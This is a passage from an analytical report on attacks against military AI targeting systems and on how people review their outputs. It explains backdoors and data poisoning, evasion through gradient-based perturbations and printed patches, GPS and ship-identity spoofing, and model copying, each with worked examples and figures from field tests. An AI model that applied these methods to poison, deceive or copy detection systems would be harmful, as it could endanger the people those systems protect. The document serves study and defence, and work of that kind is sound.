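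This threat to a system like Maven would mostly be indirect, through a borrowed model that somebody else had trained on web images, because classified drone footage doesn't come from expired websites. The threat would have been more direct for Raven Sentry, which used news reports and social media posts to forecast attacks in Afghanistan. Insurgents who knew this could have posted false reports about one district before attacking another, though there is no public evidence that they tried.

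Developers often start from a model trained by another organisation and retrain part of it for their own task. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive this. They took their compromised network for American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for a network built from an uncompromised model. A buyer who compared their accuracy on clean signs would therefore have chosen the compromised network. Its accuracy fell to 61.6% when the trigger was present.

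*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reports experiments in which retraining a poisoned model on a small amount of trusted data greatly weakened the backdoor, even though the defender didn't know how the attacker had planted it. This result may be more hopeful than Gu and colleagues' because they left the earlier layers unchanged, and those contained the parts of the network that responded to the trigger. If so, a military buyer would be safer retraining the whole model, but this takes more computing power and enough trusted data.

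### Intrusion that leaves the model alone

An ordinary break-in to the software around the model may be enough to give a commander a false picture, even if the intruder never touches the model. The invented vehicle detector from earlier found 40 of 50 vehicles at a threshold of 0.7 and 25 at 0.9. An intruder who raised the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase the number of missed vehicles from 10 to 25, and any test of the model itself would still give the old results. An intruder could also delete a building from the no-strike list or move a detection to different coordinates.

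The US Army found weaknesses that could allow this in an early version of its Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) platform, which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. In July 2025 the Army announced that a team led by the defence company Anduril would build the prototype under a $100 million contract. Anduril's partners included Palantir and Microsoft.

On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed a memo about the security of the prototype. The memo described "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Chiulli wrote that the Army couldn't control who saw what, couldn't see what users were doing and couldn't verify that the software was secure, according to Mike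 Stone of Reuters. Because an adversary could gain "persistent undetectable access", Chiulli called for the Army to treat the system as "very high risk".

The Army replied that it had mitigated several of the risks. Leo Garciga, its chief information officer, said most problems were fixed within days or weeks and one application still needed work, according to a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news. In a Reuters story carried by The Sunday Guardian, Anduril called the findings an "outdated snapshot", and Palantir said no vulnerabilities were found in its platform.

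These replies don't necessarily contradict the memo. Chiulli assessed the whole prototype, including applications from other companies, while Palantir spoke only for its own platform. Security reviews of prototypes are also meant to find flaws, and Chiulli described a risk of intrusion without saying that one had occurred. But the replies in these reports don't include the results of a second assessment, so outsiders have to trust that the flaws were repaired. This matters more now that the prototype has led to a larger contract. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, working with Palantir, to provide the platform's common data layer, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

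Weaker enemies may be able to attempt intrusions too. Saltini argues that attacking an AI system often takes less expertise and fewer resources than designing and training one, and she notes that North Korea has already used AI to help with offensive cyber operations. She doesn't estimate how much AI reduces the expertise or resources needed for an attack. If AI does reduce the skill that attackers need, armed forces shouldn't count on a shortage of skilled attackers to protect their smaller suppliers.

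### Defences and what they leave open

The NSA and its partners recommend that organisations record where each piece of data came from and every change to it. The record should be a log that people can add to but can't rewrite. If a labeller later turns out to be working for an enemy, the owner can use the log to find every image the labeller handled, remove those images and retrain the model. But data with a flawless history can still be false, as when a satellite image shows a decoy.

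Digital signatures protect data after someone has approved it. Software computes a short code from the file, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The person who approves the file then signs the code with a secret key. The NSA and its partners advise developers to stop a training run if the dataset fails this kind of check. The check would catch a picture that somebody swapped after buying an expired web address, but not false labels that a corrupt labeller added before the signature, because the signature would then certify the poisoned version.

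Access controls limit how much any one person or stolen account can change. One sensible arrangement would have different people label images and approve datasets, and let neither group change the threshold. An intruder would then need several accounts to plant false data and get it into a model. People in different roles could still work together to get around this separation, and administrators can often grant themselves any rights they lack. Separation also depends on the basic controls that Chiulli found missing from the NGC2 prototype, because without a record of what users do, nobody can tell whether they have stayed within their rights.

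Defenders can also look for the backdoor itself. Some methods search the data for unusual examples before training, though these work best when the attacker has poisoned a large share. Others examine the finished model and try to reconstruct the trigger by looking for a small pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many images. If they find one, the model may have a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues note that most of these methods assume a fixed pattern. Such methods would probably struggle with a trigger like an umbrella held overhead, which looks different in every image.

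Testers can't distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without making some assumption about the attack. A model might link snow with enemy tanks because an attacker planted the connection, or because most photographs of the tanks were taken in winter. The model behaves the same way in both cases. This partly helps testers, since a search for misleading cues can find both planted and accidental ones, and both need correcting.

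Another defence can guarantee mathematically that a limited number of changed labels won't alter a system's answer. Developers divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. If the division doesn't depend on the labels, each changed label can affect only one model, and switching one vote reduces the winning margin by two. To guarantee an answer against 225 changed labels, the margin therefore has to be more than 450 votes, which requires more than 450 models. If they shared the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each model would have only about 110 to learn from, probably too few to be accurate. Developers would have to accept a weaker guarantee or a less accurate system.

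Monitoring a system in use may reveal an attack that got past the other defences. The NSA and its partners suggest that a gradual decline in accuracy is more likely to come from changing conditions, and an abrupt one from an attack. That rule seems unreliable in war, where conditions also change abruptly. For example, snow and turretless tanks confused Maven's models in Ukraine without any tampering. An attacker could also poison the data slowly, and a backdoor causes no decline until someone uses its trigger.

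## Deceiving or copying a system in use

An enemy who can't reach a model's training data or surrounding software can often still change what the model's sensors record. In an evasion attack, the enemy alters the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong answer. Unlike poisoning or a backdoor, this can work on a model that honest developers trained on clean data.

### How a small change alters the label

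Suppose a very simple detector measures two features of a shape, the sharpness of its edges (x₁) and the length of its shadow (x₂), each on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates a score

$$s = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2$$

and labels the shape a launcher if s is above zero. The points where s is exactly zero form a line called the decision boundary. A launcher with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4 scores 0.2, so the detector finds it.

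If the crew drapes a net over the launcher, reducing the edge sharpness from 0.6 to 0.53, the score falls to −0.01 and the detector misses the launcher. Shortening the shadow by the same 0.07 lowers the score only to 0.13, which still raises an alarm. An attacker who knows the weights, 3 and 1, therefore knows which small change to make.

Real images give the attacker far more to work with. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Changing each one by at most ε can lower a linear score by as much as

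$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

where the w's are the weights. If every weight is 0.05 or −0.05 and the attacker shifts each number by 0.01 in the harmful direction, the score drops by about 1.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.03. This is how a model can cope well with ordinary noise but fail on a change too faint for a person to notice.

For small changes to an image, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear model. In place of fixed weights, the attacker uses the gradient, which gives each pixel's effect on the score near that particular image. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the American research institute RAND, measured how much the attacker has to know. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 that classified 73% of clean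 images correctly. Attackers without a copy of the network had to train a substitute and calculate their changes on that.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|
| Everything | 8% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy helped surprisingly little, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the substitutes may have been unusually close to the original because CIFAR-10 images are all much alike. The attackers could also edit every pixel, which an enemy usually can't do to drone video without breaking into the network that carries it.

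### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, computed to mislead a detector, that an attacker puts on or near an object. It changes the scene, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the system. To compute the pattern, the attacker tests it at many sizes, rotations and light levels, and penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested patches on three real cars. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector, a version of YOLOv3 trained on overhead images. They put a 1.19 by 0.84 metre sheet on the car's roof or laid three long strips on the ground around it, then filmed the car from a building at a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres.

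The patches reduced the detector's average score for a car by between 25% and 80%. A car that normally scores 0.9 would drop to about 0.68 with the smallest reduction and 0.18 with the largest. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss the car only with the largest reduction.

Distance may explain some of this range. In sunlight, a roof patch cut the white car's score by 72% when the car was filmed from the building but by only 25% when it was filmed from the drone. For the grey car, the cuts were 75% from the building and 49% from the drone. The scenes also differed in other ways, including the patches, which the team computed separately for each scene. The strips on the ground worked better than the roof patches in edited photographs but worse outdoors. Du and colleagues tested weather only by adding artificial rain, snow and fog to photographs. This reduced the roof patches'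 effect from 71% to 62% in one scene and from 88% to 77% in the other.

A random pattern of the same size also lowered the scores in edited photographs, by 29% in one scene and 51% in the other. The outdoor tests compared cars with a computed patch to cars with no patch, so part of the effect may come from just covering the roof.

The outdoor table in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) repeats the results of Du and colleagues, so it is not a second field test. The paper's work on edited photographs strengthens the worry about random patterns. A computed roof patch reduced the detector's mean average precision, a measure out of 100 that combines precision and recall over many thresholds, from 56 to 6. A random patch reduced it to 20, a drop more than 70% as large.

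Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, subtracted the effect of a same-sized control patch from every result. In simulation, no detector then showed a net attack success rate above 2.6%, although some models that outline vehicles pixel by pixel were easier to fool. When the team printed the decals and photographed them from the air, it detected no effect. But the test was too small to rule out a success rate as high as 13%, slightly above the 12% predicted in simulation.

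The RAND team drove a Jeep around a remote desert property and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). Patches added digitally reduced detection to nearly zero on all three of the team's detectors. Printed patches could confuse the detectors at 100 feet, for instance by making them report one Jeep as two objects, but stopped working above about that height.

Du and colleagues got results at twice that height, so patches have no fixed altitude limit. Whether a patch works depends on how many pixels it covers. In the set-up that Shrestha and colleagues describe, each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a patch 2 metres wide is about 36 pixels across. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, the same patch would be about 7 pixels across, and most of its pattern would blur away.

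The camera's angle also matters, and it can help the attacker. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) covered whole vehicles with a computed pattern in a driving simulator and found that the pattern worked better from higher angles, where the camera couldn't see the tyres. But it tested distances of only 5 to 15 metres.

The newest results, in *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), concern uncrewed boats. When the attacker knew the model, a hull patch limited to printable colours made a small detector miss 6 of 33 boats (18%) and a large one miss 8 of 35 (23%). With so few images, the small detector's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 34%. When the attacker didn't know the model, the miss rate peaked at 16.7%. Glare and spray added as much as 22 percentage points in the most severe conditions, while rough seas made little difference.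 The patch never made a detector label a hostile boat as something harmless.

### Decoys, false signals and faked images

Older methods of deception don't require knowledge of the model. A net or a coat of paint can hide a vehicle from both people and detectors, while an inflatable tank causes false positives. The hypothetical detector from earlier raised 60 alarms, of which 40 were right. If an enemy puts out 100 decoys and the detector flags 80 of them, only 40 of 140 alarms are right, and precision falls from 67% to 29%. Analysts then have to check more than twice as many alarms to find the same vehicles.

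An enemy can also send false data to a system whose models work perfectly. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System. Receivers generally can't verify these messages, so a false one can make a ship appear where there isn't one. In satellite-navigation spoofing, a transmitter imitates the faint signals from GPS or similar satellites, so a receiver calculates the wrong position. A drone deceived this way might recognise a truck correctly but report it several kilometres from where it is.

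Faking a satellite image used to require a skilled editor, but generative models can now add or remove a building convincingly. An attacker still has to get the fake into the system, which is difficult when the images come from a government's own satellites and easier when analysts collect them from social media. An object-detection model can't catch the fake, because it is designed to report a launcher whenever an image appears to show one.

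Zhang and colleagues compared simple tricks with adversarial ones in two experiments. In the first, they simulated corner reflectors, which are cheap metal shapes about a foot wide that show up as bright spots on radar. Placing the reflectors on vehicles reduced a radar detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32, while scattering them at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised its score back to 56.

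The second experiment used software that identifies speakers by voice, which was 82% accurate on unaltered Mandarin recordings. Accuracy fell to 70% under a well-known adversarial attack, 56% with added static, and 32% at a lower sampling rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the adversarial attack was designed to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. Still, the results show that an enemy could make such software much less accurate without advanced mathematics.

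Crude tricks are often easy to notice. Analysts can spot static in a recording or a bright cluster on radar, and send another sensor to look. Many adversarial patterns are conspicuous too. *VFACamou* (2026) tries to solve this with clothing meant to blend in for human observers and still evade detectors on drones. It reports significantly lower detection rates across eight detectors.

### Copying a model and exposing its training data

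An attacker who can send inputs to a model and record its answers may be able to copy it. The two-feature detector has only three unknown numbers, so an attacker can work them all out from three queries that return scores. The input (0, 0) gives −2, (1, 0) gives 1 and (0, 1) gives −1, so the weights are 3 and 1 and the constant is −2. A large neural network has millions of such numbers, so copying it usually means training a substitute on a great many of its answers. The substitute won't be identical, but it may be close enough to use for planning an evasion attack.

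Outsiders can't normally query a military model, but an enemy might capture a drone carrying one, break into a network, or buy a commercial product built on the same model.

Queries can also reveal which examples a model was trained on. Models often give higher confidence scores to examples from their training data than to new ones. If a detector scores one photograph of a launcher at 0.99 and similar photographs at about 0.90, the first was probably in the training set. This is only a statistical clue, and it works best on models that have memorised their training examples instead of learning general patterns.

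Saltini points out that some military models are trained on classified data, so leaks of this kind could be serious. If the builders of a launcher never shown in public find that a model reliably recognises it, they will know that someone photographed it, and perhaps from what angle. They could then hide it better or look for the source of the photographs. No one seems to have published an experiment that tried this on a military model.

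Owners can limit the number of queries, log them, and return a label without a confidence score. Commanders need that score, so withholding it from outside users makes more sense than withholding it from headquarters.

### RAND's case that the danger is overstated

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to American forces than academic research implies. They set aside attacks that alter an image's pixels directly, because an enemy who had broken into the network could do something more destructive. That leaves physical attacks, in which the enemy can't control the camera's height or angle. They estimate that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at the distances from which major surveillance systems operate, so it could hide only something that rarely moves.

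Video also gives the defender many chances to detect a vehicle. If a patch hid the vehicle in 99% of frames, a model checking 30 frames a second would still detect it about every 3.3 seconds. Once the defender notices an attack, it is often easy to retrain the model against that pattern.

Later work mostly supports them on printed patches. Shrestha and colleagues found no effect outdoors, and the hull patch left most of the boats visible. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees that academic attacks may fail in real situations, and says ordinary cyber attacks on the AI are often more practical for someone who has access. But armed forces can't dismiss attacks that depend on a break-in, because the Army's own review of its NGC2 prototype warned that an intruder could gain undetectable access.

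The video argument is weaker than the 3.3-second figure suggests because it assumes, as the report states, that errors in different frames are independent. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next hundred, and the vehicle could go undetected for long stretches. The argument doesn't apply to a satellite that takes one picture as it passes over, though the patch would have to be much larger to work there.

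RAND's argument is harder to make for small drones, because many fly low enough for a poster-sized patch to cover plenty of pixels, as it did for Du and colleagues. RAND's Jeep test was also quite limited. It used one vehicle, one method of making patches and one family of detectors, and two of those detectors had not been trained on desert images.

The study also left out decoys, so its reassuring conclusion applies only to hiding. It describes audio attacks as a greater concern and cites a newer attack on speaker recognition that needs no inside knowledge of the system. That attack succeeded 70–100% of the time when played through the air, although mostly in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

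A printed patch seems a poor way to hide a moving vehicle from a high-altitude sensor. An enemy with decoys and netting has little reason to try it, unless low-flying drones are the main threat.

### Defences

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model, label the altered images correctly and retrain the model on them. RAND's radar detector recovered this way, which shows that the method can work well against a known trick. It works less well against a new one, and an attacker who learns about the retraining can compute another pattern. Saltini notes that making AI more resilient often reduces its performance.

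Some defences make a model more vulnerable or less accurate. Zhang and colleagues considered splitting the training data to build several models, so that the owner could switch to another if an enemy stole the first. With three models, each trained on a third of the data, accuracy under attack was 10–12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all of it. Scrambling the pixels before classification made attacks much less effective but reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by about 20%.

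Checking the input at several scales looks more promising, since a patch that works at one size tends to fail at others. If detectors give different results for the same image at different sizes, the software can send it to a person. For boats, *When appearance and motion disagree* evaluates a check on whether a vessel moves like the type identified on camera.

Adding radar to a camera system can make it harder to fool, because a printed pattern doesn't change a radar echo. How much this helps depends on how the software combines the two sensors. Suppose a pattern raises the camera's miss rate from 10% to 30%, while the radar independently misses 10%. If either sensor can raise an alarm, the system misses 3% of vehicles. If both have to agree, it misses 37%, compared with 19% before the attack. Requiring agreement produces fewer false alarms, but it makes evasion easier.

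Several sensors can also fail together. In March 2018, an experimental Uber car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Zhang and colleagues, the car's software reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded the record of her movement each time. They recommend that military systems keep a history of each object, even when its label changes.

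They also compare evasion to the contest over radar in the Second World War, in which the side that noticed and fixed a failure sooner gained an advantage. Software fixes can go out in hours, but noticing an evasion attack may take much longer because the system gives no alert when it misses a hidden vehicle. Regular spot checks of images in which the model found nothing are probably the only reliable way to discover such an attack.

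### GARD and SABER

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, created a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to develop defences that are not limited to specific attacks known in advance (DARPA, 2019). Its clearest results are tools, including Armory, a test bed where researchers try defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme and covers evasion, poisoning, model copying and attempts to infer training data (DARPA, 2021).

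In March 2024 a DARPA official said the agency had passed GARD's defensive technology to the Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). There seem to be no public figures on how much the technology reduces successful attacks on a military system, so it is hard to tell how close GARD came to a general defence.

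The successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests whether attacks work in the field. DARPA says most demonstrations of such attacks took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model. SABER is meant to set up a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. It will test autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the programme covers predictive models but not language models, and the team may also tamper with the software that runs the model.

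BAE Systems won a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). No results from the programme appear to be public yet. If SABER publishes success rates against complete systems, outsiders could check RAND's conclusion under conditions closer to those of a fielded weapon than a test using a Jeep with a poster on it.

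## How people review and act on the predictions

If a detector misreads an image, the last protection is usually the person who reviews its output before anyone acts on it. Officials and suppliers cite this safeguard more often than any other. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that in the war with Iran humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express. How well this works depends on what the reviewer can see, how much time they have, and whether they tend to trust the software too much or too little.

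### Relying too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as attacking a truck because the software labelled it a missile launcher. An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no alert, such as trusting an old record because no warning appeared beside it.

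Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject software's advice and rely on one's own judgement even when there is evidence that the software is more reliable.

Both tendencies have contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the American Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification led to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) note in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that the crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of aversion. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead.

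Whether someone relies too much on a system depends on how reliable it is. Accepting every recommendation may be sensible if 999 in 1,000 are right, but foolish if only 600 are. The acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't prove automation bias or careful review.

### Testing the public and future officers

In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia, decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten more aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and some of the aircraft's features were hidden. In most rounds they received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.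 The advice was right about half the time, regardless of the description.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make operators trust it more than they would with no course.

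The 16% is the least certain of these figures because few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both of the survey's AI knowledge questions fully correctly. Half the advice was good, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily automation bias. Participants also got only 53% of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer.

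In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which anyone could find the right answer by checking the picture against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
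| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Their training may explain this, but Kahn and colleagues, one of whom works at West Point, say they can't prove it. They adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice accuracy, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. They didn't adjust for nationality, although the public sample came from all nine countries, or for the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common. Knowing more about AI made no detectable difference in the adjusted results, which counts against the idea that the cadets did better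 because they understood the technology.

The last row of the table, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, probably overstates how often people refused good advice. Each cadet did five easy rounds, and an AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, so there should have been about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The table has 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, even though the paper describes filtering for advice that contradicted it. A cadet who was right from the start had nothing to switch to but would still count as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer.

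The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The matched public sample hardly distinguished between the two. Making this distinction didn't help the cadets in the experiment, because the description was unrelated to the quality of the advice, but it would help with real software if the description were true.

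### From a survey to an operations room

Participants in both surveys gave their own answer before they saw any advice. An operator using Maven sees a map on which the software has already marked potential targets, and may never form an independent opinion. The 8.3% figure therefore doesn't show that trained officers catch about 92% of a system's errors.

The advice in the surveys was also wrong about half the time, which gives people a reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Improving a system could therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch, because a reviewer who has approved 500 correct targets in a row will probably look less carefully at the next one.

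Neither survey measured errors of omission, because participants couldn't change an answer unless they had first received advice. The participants also worked alone and briefly (the cadets took a median of 12 minutes), with no lives at stake and no commander waiting for an answer. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying teams next. They point out that if standing procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, and testing individuals wouldn't detect it.

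### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the US responsible, according to an NPR interview in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), although the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. The Pentagon has not released its full investigation. Most of what is known about how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

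Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base in the same compound. Images from 2016 showed a separate entrance to the school and a fence between it and the base, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A playground and sports markings were visible from above years before the attack.

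An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the US military uses to develop targets, so the database still listed the site as a military facility. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the problem to old infrastructure. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record.

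In February 2026 negotiations with Iran collapsed, and planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. They used Maven to combine intelligence and set priorities. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed targets. Investigators reportedly found that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout. CENTCOM had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team checked the site. US forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

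The mistake was in a record that people had made years earlier and that Maven passed on. None of these accounts describes a vision model misclassifying a school as a barracks. Several people reviewed the target, but if they all started from the same record, their agreement added little evidence that the record was right.

### Conflicting explanations

Less than three weeks after the attack, Albergotti (2026) gave one of the earliest explanations in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor. His sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.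 His argument about what software could have done is reasonable, but it doesn't show that anyone had set up the military's software to run such checks.

CNN's sources described a later failure in which the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The reports don't say whether this platform was part of Maven.

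A Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, reported that Pentagon investigators identified over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated images as contributing factors in the strike. Some military personnel had expected Maven to notice outdated or inconsistent information about a target. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to Bloomberg, the company later added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. This suggests that Maven had lacked a check some of its users were relying on, though it isn't an admission of fault.

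These accounts mostly concern different stages of the process, so all of them could be true. If staff assumed the record was sound because Maven raised no alert, they made an error of omission, the kind the West Point experiment couldn't measure. If commanders saw alerts and bypassed them, they ignored correct advice from software. That resembles algorithm aversion, except that the reported motive was haste, not distrust. Training staff to be more sceptical of Maven wouldn't stop a commander who knows the intelligence is old from approving the target.

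Humans and AI also affected each other, so blaming only one leaves out part of the cause. People entered the wrong record and failed to correct it, but Maven helped planners prepare far more targets in a few days than they could have by hand, which left less time to check each one. Albergotti himself writes that the more immediate worry is whether reviewers can keep up.

A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council reached a harsher conclusion in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the US knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If accurate, CNN's report of bypassed warnings would support that finding. The mission also said the US relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. The press accounts of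 the Pentagon inquiry don't mention this intelligence. The US State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

### The death toll and the unreleased report

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) has the most detailed count, listing 156 people, of whom 120 were pupils, 26 were staff, nine were parents and one worked at a nearby clinic. A prosecutor in Minab announced the same total in April, and the UN mission cited it, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*. Bloomberg reports at least 123 children among more than 150 dead.

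Cohen reports 168 children and 14 adults killed, citing Iranian state media, but the Associated Press story in Gulf News cites state media for a total of 168 deaths. One of these reports may have confused the number of children with the total number of dead. The count of 156 seems the most reliable because it comes with details of who the victims were, although nobody has published a final count.

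The Pentagon's investigator submitted a first report in April, according to members of Congress, and CENTCOM has kept it since. An official told CNN that the delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years. In mid-October, Bloomberg's sources said advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Both chambers of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release. On 27 November, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not disclosed the report's conclusions. No official release is known.

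The secrecy may also have made it harder to prevent a repeat. Cohen's sources said CENTCOM gave only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used them to avoid the same mistakes. The Pentagon also hadn't ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, and a US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

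### How much time a review takes

Human review can't be much of a safeguard if the reviewers don't have time to look. Suppose there are R reviewers, each of whom spends h hours a day on actual review. If they have to check N targets a day and k people check each target separately, the number of minutes available per check is

$$t = \frac{60 \times R \times h}{N \times k}$$

The next table uses 1,000 targets a day, eight hours of review per person and two separate checks of each target.

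| Reviewers | Minutes per check |
|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 12 |
| 100 | 24 |
| 250 | 60 |

The 18th Airborne Corps's whole targeting team in its Maven exercises had about 20 people. Even 4.8 minutes is far longer than the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer reported spending on each Lavender target. Kahn and colleagues think the officer's account was probably wrong.

Suppose a basic check takes 30 minutes: 10 to compare a new satellite image with an old one, 10 to read the record and search for notes in other databases, 5 to look at public maps and business listings, and 5 to write down a decision. These times are guesses, but each step might have revealed the school in Minab. Checking 1,000 targets twice would take 1,000 hours, or one eight-hour day for 125 people. A team of 20 could check only 160 targets twice in a day, so if the force attacked all 1,000 that day, 840 would not get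 both checks.

Reviewers don't have to wait until the last few days to check fixed sites. Giving each of 10,000 sites the same two half-hour checks once a year would take 10,000 hours, or about six people working full time at 1,600 hours a year. Between 2016 and 2026, yearly checks would have given reviewers about ten chances to notice the fence in Minab. Keeping a list current in peacetime seems easier than finding 125 qualified reviewers on the first day of a war.

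The military would still have to find and train the six people. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. An annual check also does little for moving targets, such as a missile launcher that arrived at a site an hour ago. A commander who wants thorough review of moving targets has to add reviewers, approve fewer targets or accept delays, and some launchers will leave before the review is finished.

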